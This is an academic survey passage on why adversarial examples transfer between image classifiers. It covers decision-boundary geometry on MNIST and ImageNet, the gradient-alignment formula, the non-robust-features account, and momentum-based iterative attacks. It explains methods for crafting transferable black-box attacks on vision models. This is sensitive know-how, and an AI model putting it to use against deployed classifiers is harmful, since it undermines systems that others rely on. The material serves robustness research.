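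Tramèr and different colleagues made a similar count on ImageNet in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), using the ℓ∞ norm and searching for up to 100 adversarial directions around each of 500 pictures. For an ordinary Inception-v3, they found more than 50 directions for 30% of the pictures. They also tested Kurakin and colleagues' Inception-v3, which had single-step adversarial training. With the two larger budgets, of 10 and 16 colour steps, they found no directions for about 80% of the pictures and at least 90 for most of the others. The search follows the network's own gradient and fails if gradient masking has made that gradient misleading, so finding no directions doesn't show that the boundary was far away.

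The same paper corrects the term "subspace", since the adversarial changes form something more like a cone, whose dimension depends on how large a change is allowed. A subspace would have to include the original image, which is not adversarial, and scaling down an adversarial change can make it harmless.

### What the boundaries look like on ImageNet

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) plotted the decision boundaries of five ImageNet models: three ResNets, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They varied a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. They then recorded the label each model gave at every point of the resulting plane.

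The boundaries of the correctly labelled region lay close together for all five models, even though the models' gradients at the same image were nearly perpendicular to one another. For every model, the region was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. This was true even in the direction opposite the gradient, where a small move makes the correct label more certain. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss, which means that after a long enough move the original gradient no longer points in the direction that increases the loss.

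VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region where it gave wrong answers, which the other four models lacked. An adversarial example that lands in such a hole fools only VGG-16. The minimum distance can therefore be misleading, because the first label change along a line may be at the edge of a hole and not of the main region. Moving further along a line usually helps an example transfer, but not always. Liu and colleagues found that the changes that transferred could fall into several separate intervals along one line, so they had to search for the shortest one in small steps instead of repeatedly halving the distance.

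Outside the correct region the models agreed less. All three ResNets first misclassified the fish as an orange, but further out even their labels differed. Across the whole plane each model used between 9 and 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so a targeted attack that moves along a single gradient would usually not reach its target label.

The researchers drew a second plane for a targeted attack, using an example crafted on four of the models at once. The regions that those four models assigned to the chosen wrong label lined up well. The fifth model, ResNet-101, also had such a region, with nearly the same centre but a much smaller area. All these drawings are based on a single photograph, and two planes are a tiny part of a space with about 150,000 dimensions, so they illustrate the geometric account but are only a weak test of it.

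### Two objections to the account

Adversarial examples do not always transfer equally well in both directions, as the VGG results above show, but they should if similar decision boundaries cause transfer. Models with similar boundaries should also give the same wrong answers, so targeted attacks should transfer as well as untargeted ones, but they usually transfer less well.

Katzir and Elovici reply that one should look at each adversarial example separately rather than at overall similarity. An example transfers exactly when the original and altered pictures lie on opposite sides of one of the target's boundaries. This is true by the definition of transfer, so it cannot explain why the boundaries of separately trained models lie so close together.

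Tramèr defines the gap between two models' decision boundaries as the distance between them along a direction the attacker computes on the substitute, so swapping the models changes the direction and therefore the gap. The anemone fish example suggests that an untargeted attack needs only the edge of the correct region to be in the same place on both models, while a targeted attack also needs the regions beyond that edge to match.

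Katzir and Elovici name the training data, the learning algorithm and chance as the factors that determine a decision boundary. Where the input space contains few training pictures, training hardly adjusts the network, so its random starting parameters largely determine where the boundary runs. In the MNIST version of their random-start experiment, the share of targets that an example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples from the same digit and 0.18 among all examples. On this simple task, an example's success therefore depended mostly on the digit it came from and very little on how the attacker changed that digit.

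### Distances on ImageNet

On MNIST the attack overshot the boundaries by a wide margin, but distances on ImageNet look very different. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (*Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, 2023) used Inception-v3 as the substitute and measured how far an image must move along the sign of the substitute's gradient before each target model changes its label. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

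| Target | Along the ordinary gradient | Along the averaged boundary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 39.64 | 21.17 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 40.15 | 19.23 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.70 | 21.81 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 54.73 | 41.60 |

The usual perturbation budget in such tests is 16, far below all the averages in the first column. A few images very far from the boundary can raise an average, so many images may still cross the boundary within the budget. But the typical ImageNet attack has little margin, and the choice of direction matters much more than it did on MNIST.

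The last column comes from an attack that uses points near the boundary. Zeng and colleagues move the picture in a random direction until the substitute's label changes, then shrink the move until the label changes back. They do this 20 times and average the gradients at the 20 resulting points, where two models' gradients are slightly more alike than at the original picture. Using the averaged gradient shortened the distance to the undefended targets' boundaries by 39% to 52%, but the distance to the defended target's boundary by only 24%. The defended target was trained on adversarial examples from other, fixed models, and its boundary was the farthest away in both columns.

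Zeng and colleagues also compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. Along what they call natural directions, the boundaries of two transformers were about 82 and 83 steps away, and those of two Inception models were 66 and 68 steps away. They take this as a sign that transformers are more robust. But along adversarial directions, the transformers' boundaries were 24 and 26 steps away, and the Inception models' were 26 and 34. Transformers may well tolerate arbitrary changes better, but these distances are no reason to expect them to resist adversarial ones.

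### After modern adversarial training

Early adversarial training left the boundary almost where it was, which raises the question of whether later forms do the same. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the boundary during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They estimated its distance from the data points with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly makes a linear approximation of the network, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and stops when the predicted label changes.

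In ordinary training, the average distance from the pictures to the decision boundary jumped after the first epoch, then kept falling while the network was still becoming more accurate. The boundary was equally close to training and test pictures. In adversarial training, the distance stayed relatively high. The networks had the same design in both cases, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why ordinary training brings the boundary so close.

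Paiton and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using two CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each of 100 images that both networks classified correctly, they searched for the direction with the nearest decision boundary, then for the nearest boundary at right angles to that direction, and so on up to 50 directions. The table gives accuracy after moving the images a given ℓ2 distance in the first direction and in the tenth.

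| Length | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

The measurements show that adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the pictures, although a sentence in the paper's abstract can be read as saying the opposite. The ordinary network's boundary was within 0.25 of nearly every picture, while the robust network's was more than 0.5 away from most. For those pictures, the gap between the two boundaries must be larger than the distance to the ordinary one. Tramèr's team had found the reverse for early adversarial training, where the gap of 0.63 was well below the minimum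 distance of 1.64.

For both networks, the distance grew smoothly and slowly from one direction to the next, with no sign that wrong answers occur only in a few narrow regions. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, showed the same pattern, and the type of training affected the distance far more than the network's design did. Two ordinary networks of different designs thus have boundaries at similar distances. This is consistent with adversarial examples transferring between them but does not establish it, because Paiton and colleagues measured each network separately, and two boundaries can be equally far from a picture in different directions.

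They also measured curvature, or how quickly a boundary bends away from a flat surface. They derived a new formula for it and checked it on spheres, whose curvature is known. Two earlier formulas gave wrong values for spheres. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both close to adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The boundary bent most in the directions the attack had found. It bent less in random directions, where the type of training also made less difference. A flatter boundary should make the gradient a more reliable guide to the direction that crosses it, whereas gradient masking makes the gradient less reliable.

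Finally, Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of wrong classes near a picture by computing the entropy of the wrong labels, which is zero if all 50 directions lead to the same class and grows as the labels spread more evenly over several classes. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised this entropy for eight of the ten classes. It rose from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats, but fell for birds and ships (from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships). In the larger network it rose for only six classes, and the average barely changed (from 1.59 to 1.66). Adversarial training may tend to bring a wider variety of wrong classes near a picture, but two networks with such different results are weak evidence for a general rule.

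Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further out in some directions than in others. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measured the distance to the boundary separately for coarse patterns, such as gradual changes of brightness across the picture, and for fine-grained, high-frequency ones. For the fine-grained patterns, the distance was far larger in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. A transferred perturbation made of fine noise would therefore need to be much larger to fool an adversarially trained target, while one made of broad patterns would lose less of its effect.

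### Accurate models that need not share adversarial examples

Transfer is well documented but not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues considered the hypothesis that if two models are accurate on a task and neither is robust, adversarial examples made on one will transfer to the other. They found one case in which it holds and another in which it fails.

In the first case, the models were trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack shifts each digit in the direction from the average of its own class towards the average of the other, which requires no model. A shift of length 4 reduced the accuracy of every type of model.

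| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Tramèr and colleagues proved that shifting inputs along the difference between the class averages will make a model misclassify some of them if two conditions hold. First, the model's final linear layer must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in the model's internal features. Second, shifting the pixels must move the features along that same difference. On this task, every linear or quadratic model that failed the first condition was inaccurate, and quadratic features, which include products of two pixels as well as single pixels, satisfied the second. Any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model will therefore share some adversarial examples.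 The convolutional network did not satisfy the second condition, but it still mislabelled 24% of the shifted digits.

Tramèr and colleagues built the counterexample with only a small change to the pictures. They let pixels take negative as well as positive values and marked two pixels in the centre of each digit. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so their product identifies the class perfectly. To use invented values, a 3 might have (0.5, −0.5) and a product of −0.25, while a 7 might have (0.5, 0.5) or (−0.5, −0.5) and a product of 0.25. A quadratic model learns to rely on this product, but a linear model cannot use it because it only adds pixels.

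Before the change, adversarial examples of length 4 transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models could still be fooled by small perturbations, but not by the same ones. An ordinary gradient attack on the shape of the digit fooled only the linear model, while reversing the sign of the product of the two centre pixels fooled only the quadratic model. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both models.

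This example refutes the hypothesis in its general form. A model can be easy to fool for an attacker with access to its internals and still withstand adversarial examples from an accurate substitute trained on the same pictures. This is of little practical help to a defender, because an attacker with a quadratic substitute would quickly find the weakness, and nobody designs real photographs to carry a clue that only one type of model can use. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has this property. But the example does show that training on the same task is not enough to bring two models' boundaries together along the directions an attacker would choose, and that the models must also rely on some of the same features of the picture.

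## Why perturbations point the same way in different models

A transfer attack succeeds if the change that raises the substitute's loss also raises the target's loss enough to switch its predicted label. This depends on how steep the target's loss is and how closely its steepest direction matches the substitute's. The best-known explanation for why separately trained models have similar steepest directions is that they have learned the same fragile patterns from the data.

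### The first-order formula

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the effect of a transfer attack from the two models' input gradients. Write ĝ for the substitute's gradient at a picture x and g for the target's. A small change δ raises the target's loss by roughly

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ δ · g

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε, treating the substitute's loss as linear, spends the whole budget along the substitute's gradient, so δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖. Substituting this gives

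rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is the gradient alignment. A white-box attacker would follow g itself, with a cosine of 1, and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. The alignment is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that the transfer attack achieves. The length of the substitute's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

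Suppose the perturbation budget is 2 and there are two targets, each of which changes its label once its loss has risen by 0.8. The loss gradient has length 3 for the ordinary target and 0.5 for the robust target.

| Attack | cos θ | Rise in ordinary target's loss | Rise in robust target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly aligned substitute | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Better-aligned substitute | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
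| White-box | 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

Even the poorly aligned substitute fools the ordinary target. Tripling the alignment triples the rise in both targets' losses, but the robust target still gives the right answer. The white-box attack fools the robust target, but a substitute would need an alignment of at least 0.8 to fool it.

The formula also helps explain why adversarial examples transferred between ImageNet models even though Liu and colleagues found the models' gradients to be nearly perpendicular, as described in the previous section. In a space of 150,528 colour values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, with a given gradient. A cosine of 0.1 is nearly 40 times larger than that, and is enough for an attack to transfer to a steep target, even though the two directions are still close to perpendicular.

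For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of the substitute's sign:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ) gᵢ ≤ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The right-hand side is the white-box effect. Each value where the two signs agree adds |gᵢ| to the sum, and each where they disagree subtracts it, so a wrong sign reduces the effect only slightly where the target's gradient is small. Suppose the target's gradient is (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) and the substitute's is (0.1, −0.2, −0.1). The signs agree on the first two values, so the loss rises by ε(0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.6ε, which is 75% of the white-box rise of 0.8ε.

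An ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes, so the attacker concentrates them on the few input values with the largest gradients. Transfer then depends on whether the same values have the largest gradients in the target model.

Under the formula from Demontis and colleagues, transfer between two models can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Swapping the substitute and the target leaves the cosine unchanged, but the formula always uses the target's gradient length. The rise needed to change the label also differs between models, although the formula does not include it.

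### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the target's gradient stays the same throughout the move. Demontis and colleagues expect this to hold for small changes, and for larger ones if the model is linear or its loss has little curvature. The usual attacks on deep networks often make changes too large for the assumption to hold. In Liu and colleagues' plots of the anemone fish, even moving a short way backwards along VGG-16's gradient led to a wrong label, although the formula predicts that the loss will fall in that direction.

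*The Scissors Effect* (2026) measured this limit for single images. It compared iterative attacks with and without input diversity, a technique that randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient. Across eight pairs of ImageNet models, the alignment of gradient signs at the clean image had almost no association (0.02) with whether resizing changed the outcome for that image. The association was 0.22 for alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps and 0.34 for the target's margin tracked along the same path. In all eight pairs, resizing changed the average alignment and the success rate in the same direction. Alignment therefore matters, but measuring it only at the clean image can miss its effect, partly because alignment can fall as an iterative attack proceeds.

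A cosine cannot exceed 1, so under the formula no transfer attack can do more damage than a white-box one. This limit does not hold under gradient masking, because the target's gradient may be close to zero at the original image while the loss rises steeply a little farther away.

### The variance of the substitute's loss

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which does not come out of the derivation. Suppose the attacker had trained the substitute on a different sample of the same kind of data. The loss at a given point would then have been different, and its variance over such samples is

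V = E[ L̂² ] − ( E[ L̂ ] )²

where L̂ is the substitute's loss and E is the average over training sets. If V is large, a peak that the attack finds on one substitute may not exist on another trained in the same way, and is therefore unlikely to exist on the target. Models that fit their training data very closely tend to have a high V. Penalising large weights during training, called regularization, lowers it.

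This suggests using a simple, strongly regularized substitute. The experiments that follow support the advice, but they do not separate the effect of variance from that of alignment. A linear classifier's loss has no separate peaks where an attack could get stuck. If its loss varies between training sets, its weights must also vary, and those weights determine the direction of its gradient.

### Experiments on digits, malware and faces

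In their main experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained substitutes and targets on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s and did not query the targets. For each learning method, they trained a complex model with little or no regularization and a simple one with more. The table gives the average error rate of 12 targets under transfer attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2. Without an attack, the targets' error rates were between 1% and 3%.

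| Type of substitute | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier (linear, fitted by least squares) | 21% | 43% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

The simple version was always the better substitute. Simple linear support vector machines still reached 64% when Demontis and colleagues trained them on only a fifth of the substitute's data.

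The linear support vector machines show the effect of alignment most clearly, because their gradients are the same at every point. Two complex models, trained on separate digits, had an alignment of only 0.14. With a perturbation budget of 1, examples made on one gave the other an error rate of 9%, compared with 96% for a white-box attack. Two simple models had an alignment of 0.88, and the error rates were 14% for the transfer attack and 19% for the white-box attack. The complex target was far more vulnerable than the simple one to an attacker who knew its weights, but examples made on another complex model transferred poorly to it.

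Within each learning method, models with longer gradients were more vulnerable, as expected. For support vector machines with curved boundaries, Demontis and colleagues report an average gradient length of 0.16 for the complex model and 0.08 for the simple one. With a budget of 1, the two models' white-box error rates were 17% and 10%, respectively. Gradient length is an unreliable way to compare vulnerability between methods, since the complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

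The malware experiment used Android apps from the DREBIN collection, each described by which of 5,000 features it had. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, because removing them could break the app. For faces, Demontis and colleagues studied only poisoning, in which the attacker alters some of the training data to make the trained model less accurate. The same derivation applies to poisoning, but the gradient must also account for how training on the altered data changes the model. The table gives the correlations between gradient alignment and two measures of transfer.

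| Experiment | With the similarity of the two models' perturbations | With the transfer error as a share of white-box error |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial examples | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Malware, adversarial examples | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Digits, poisoning | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Faces, poisoning | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The figure of 0.99 is unsurprising because an ℓ2 attack on a linear model moves along the gradient, so similar gradients produce similar perturbations almost by definition. The second column is a more informative test, and the correlation there is strong for digits, moderate for malware and weak for poisoning. In some poisoning tests the transfer attack did more damage than the white-box one, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to smoother substitutes leading the search to better solutions. All these tasks have two classes and the models are small, so the correlations may not hold for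 ImageNet networks.

Random forests have no gradient, so the formula cannot describe them. With a budget of 1, they misclassified 43% to 54% of the altered digits, whichever substitute the attacker used. Demontis and colleagues traced this to the thresholds in the decision trees. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. This may also be why the random forests in Katzir and Elovici's experiment were so easy to fool. On malware, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much harder to fool.

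The correlations above don't show whether alignment itself causes transfer. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) tested this by adding a training penalty that pushed the gradients of different models apart. Adversarial examples that fooled one of these models tended not to fool the others, which is better evidence of causation than any of the correlations.

### Fragile patterns that both models learn

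The first-order account takes the alignment as given. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes a reason for it. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern in a picture that helps to predict the label. Some of these patterns, such as ears or a tail, are obvious to people, while others are faint and look like noise but also help to predict the label. Two models trained on similar pictures will learn many of the same faint patterns, so changing those patterns will mislead both.

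Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the worst allowed change:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

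A non-robust feature is useful, but its correlation with the label does not stay positive under attack. Suppose a feature has an average correlation of 0.5 with the label. If an attacker can lower that correlation by at most 0.2, at least 0.3 remains and the feature is robust. An attacker who can lower it by 0.8 brings it to −0.3, so the feature points to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case that connects features to gradients. The two classes have bell-shaped distributions with averages of +μ and −μ. If the measured values vary independently, the best linear classifier gives each value a weight equal to its class average divided by its variance. In an invented example with two values, the first averages ±10 with a standard deviation of 10, so its weight is 10/100 = 0.1. The second averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its weight is 1/0.25 = 4. A typical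 picture of the first class has a score of 0.1 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 5. Lowering the second value by 2 brings the score down to −3 and switches the label, while lowering the first by 2 reduces the score by only 0.2.

The data determine the weights, and therefore the direction of the gradient, so two classifiers trained independently on separate samples will have nearly the same gradient. In this model, adversarial training raises the variances that the classifier assumes. The smallest variances rise most in proportion, so the classifier relies less on the second value.

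### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the faint patterns are predictive by training networks on pictures with labels that look wrong. They changed each training picture slightly until an ordinary ResNet-50 gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. A picture of a cat might then carry the label "deer", with nothing visibly deer-like in it. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

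| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, all training pictures of a given class, such as cats, have the same wrong label, so every visible cue points to a wrong class. The network still learned to recognise many real pictures, so it must have learned from the small changes. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to make the changes instead, the CIFAR-10 accuracies fell to 25.2% and 5.8%.

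The random labels are weaker evidence because an attack might add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a deer's outline, and a network could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The "next class" version largely avoids this problem because the robust content of the original picture is much stronger than any such trace and favours the wrong answer.

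To connect these patterns with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the "next class" pictures made with the ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of each design. Designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often, including by targeted attacks. How well a design learned from these pictures gives a measure of shared features that is independent of transfer. Without such a measure, the feature account would risk being circular. However, five designs are a small sample, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could have produced both results.

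In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) deliberately built adversarial examples that did not transfer. They exploited quirks of a single model, and a network trained on them did not become a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that evaluations should distinguish these examples from those that exploit non-robust features, and proposes using a group of models to measure how much a perturbation manipulates such features.

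*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that ordinary networks respond to small, fragile patterns that usually occur inside larger, recognisable ones, and that an attacker can change the small pattern while leaving the larger one intact. On this account, the fragile patterns are mostly not separate statistical accidents in the dataset. *Defense That Attacks* reports a related finding that robust substitutes seem to target more general features, judging by maps of which pixels influence their answers.

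### Features that help only one kind of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They compared supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled pictures, with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

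For their test, Li and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a particular supervised network used, using another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. The procedure adjusts an unrelated image until it produces the same activations in the network's last internal layer as the original did. The rebuilt images are called "robust" if the network was adversarially trained and "non-robust" if it was trained in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues then trained networks on each set by all four methods and fitted a linear classifier to the features the networks had learned.

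On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning retained 79% of its original accuracy when trained on the robust pictures and 43% when trained on the non-robust ones. The worst of the four methods retained 31% on the non-robust pictures. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where supervised learning retained 64.5% of its accuracy on the non-robust pictures and contrastive learning retained 7.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one method of learning. The test favours supervised learning because a supervised network selected the features, but features selected by the other three kinds of network also transferred poorly.

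Transfer followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues made adversarial examples on networks trained by each of the four methods, always attacking through a linear classifier and the usual classification loss. The examples transferred well between supervised networks, even across three different designs (a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception model), but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

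These results cast doubt on how meaningful the features are, but not on whether supervised models share them. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature as one that correlates with the label, so a shortcut counts as useful. If anything, the transfer results support their explanation, because models that do not learn the same fragile features should not share adversarial examples. Li and colleagues do show that the training data alone do not determine which features a model learns. An attacker whose substitute has the right data and design may still fail if the target learned in a different way.

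Li and colleagues also question the claim that removing fragile features from the data is enough to make a model robust. Ilyas and colleagues had used ordinary training on the robust images and got 21.85% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images gave 0%, and adversarial training gave 70.90%. When Li and colleagues used contrastive learning on robust images and a stronger set of attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was only 0.23%. So the features in the data do not seem to be the only source of vulnerability.

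### What each account leaves unexplained

The two accounts answer different questions and are compatible. A feature that both models use contributes a common part to both gradients. Suppose each gradient consists of this common part, of length 1, and a private part of length 2, with the common part and the two private parts all at right angles to one another. The alignment is then 0.2. Halving the substitute's private part raises it to 0.32, which may be why adversarial examples from simple and undertrained substitutes transfer well. Removing that part raises the alignment only to 0.45, because the target's private part remains.

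Only the feature account helps explain which wrong label a model gives, since the first-order formula covers just the size of the rise in loss. If an attack adds features of "deer" to an image, other models that use those features should also label it "deer", as when Goodfellow and colleagues' two classifiers made the same mistakes on digits. The feature account also explains Tramèr and colleagues' result on altered digits, where two accurate models relied on different features and the same simple attack could not fool both.

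Neither account predicts how much two designs will have in common. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations made against one ResNet-18 lowered the accuracy of four other ResNets by 39 to 56 points, but worked much less well on other designs. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports weak transfer between models of the same design when only one is robust, and stronger transfer between robust models of different designs. That fits the idea that adversarial training changes which features a model uses, but confirming it would require measuring those features separately.

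## Why iterative attacks overfit the substitute, and the remedies

Iterative attacks nearly always fool the substitute, but in early tests their adversarial examples fooled other models less often than those from the single-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues measured the difference on four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starts, a third Inception-v3 that uses the ELU activation function, and Inception-v4. The table shows results for examples made on the first copy with a budget of 16/255. As described earlier, the transfer rates count only images on which the attack fooled the substitute.

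| Attack | Substitute's error rate | Transfer to second copy | Transfer to ELU version | Transfer to Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Basic iterative, 20 steps | 78% | 46% | 45% | 33% |
| Iterative least-likely class, 20 steps | 100% | 13% | 13% | 9% |

Besides using a different number of steps, the attack in the last row pushes each image towards the substitute's least likely class, so it is a targeted attack scored as an untargeted one. FGSM and the basic iterative attack both raise the loss for the correct label, so comparing those two is fairer. Across all pairs of networks, FGSM's transfer rate was 10 to 21 points higher.

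Counting only the images that fool the substitute inflates FGSM's lead over iterative attacks. FGSM fools the substitute with fewer images, and these are probably the ones that most easily fool any model. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every altered image, the lead shrank to between 1 and 10 points. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit the substitute's particular parameters, but did not test the idea.

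Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoided the filter by using 1,000 images that every model labelled correctly. They made adversarial examples on Inception-v3 with 1 to 10 steps. The plain iterative attack's success against other models gradually fell as the number of steps rose. The one-step attack is FGSM, so the table shows the results at both ends of this range.

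| Model attacked | 1 step | 10 steps | 10 steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the substitute) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

The pattern was less uniform with other substitutes. Ten plain steps did worse than one for ten of the twelve pairs of undefended models, and Inception-v3 was the target in both exceptions.

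### How the two models' gradients drift apart

The word "overfitting" comes from an analogy with training. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares the adversarial example to a network's parameters, the substitute to the training data and the target to the test data. Just as a network trained for too long on a few pictures learns their quirks, an attack that takes many steps on one network may exploit quirks that no other network shares, such as the small hole that Liu and colleagues found in the region that VGG-16 classifies correctly.

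Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tracked this process on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. They took 100 small steps on the substitute and compared the two models' gradients on the same altered image at each step. After the first few steps, the gradients pointed in increasingly different directions.

To find the cause, they split the input gradient into three factors:

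∇ₓL = (lower layers) × (upper layers, with their on/off pattern) × (p − y)

The on/off pattern records which units in the upper layers are active. The vector p holds the predicted probability of each class, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. When Li, Guo and colleagues replaced either the substitute's on/off pattern or its p − y with the target's, the attacks transferred much better. Replacing p − y seemed to help more in the early steps, and replacing the on/off pattern helped slightly more by the end.

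An invented example shows why p − y matters. The classes are cat, dog and fox, and the picture shows a cat. After a few steps, the substitute's probabilities are (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), so its p − y is (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05) and the attack keeps pushing towards "dog". The target's probabilities are still (0.60, 0.05, 0.35), so its p − y is (−0.40, 0.05, 0.35) and "fox" would be the better direction. The cosine between the two p − y vectors is about 0.63. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that this effect reinforces itself, since each step makes the substitute more confident in its mistake and its gradient less relevant to the target.

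Small steps can also make the final perturbation smaller. Most attacks with T steps use a step size of α = ε/T, so a pixel changes by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. With ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel that goes up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 from where it started, while FGSM moves every pixel by the full 16. Larger perturbations transfer better, so some of FGSM's advantage may come from size alone.

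### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' remedy was to let each step follow an accumulated gradient instead of only the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, stops one unusually large gradient from dominating. The decay factor μ controls how much weight past gradients keep. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where the accumulated gradient g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

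If the scaled gradient at one pixel is +3, then −1, then +2, the plain attack moves the pixel up, down and up again, a net change of one step. With momentum at μ = 1, the accumulated values are 3, 2 and 4, so the pixel moves up three times. Dong and colleagues confirmed that momentum made successive updates more alike. They argue that this carries the attack past peaks that exist only on the substitute, and add that the resulting perturbations are larger in the ℓ2 norm, which may also help.

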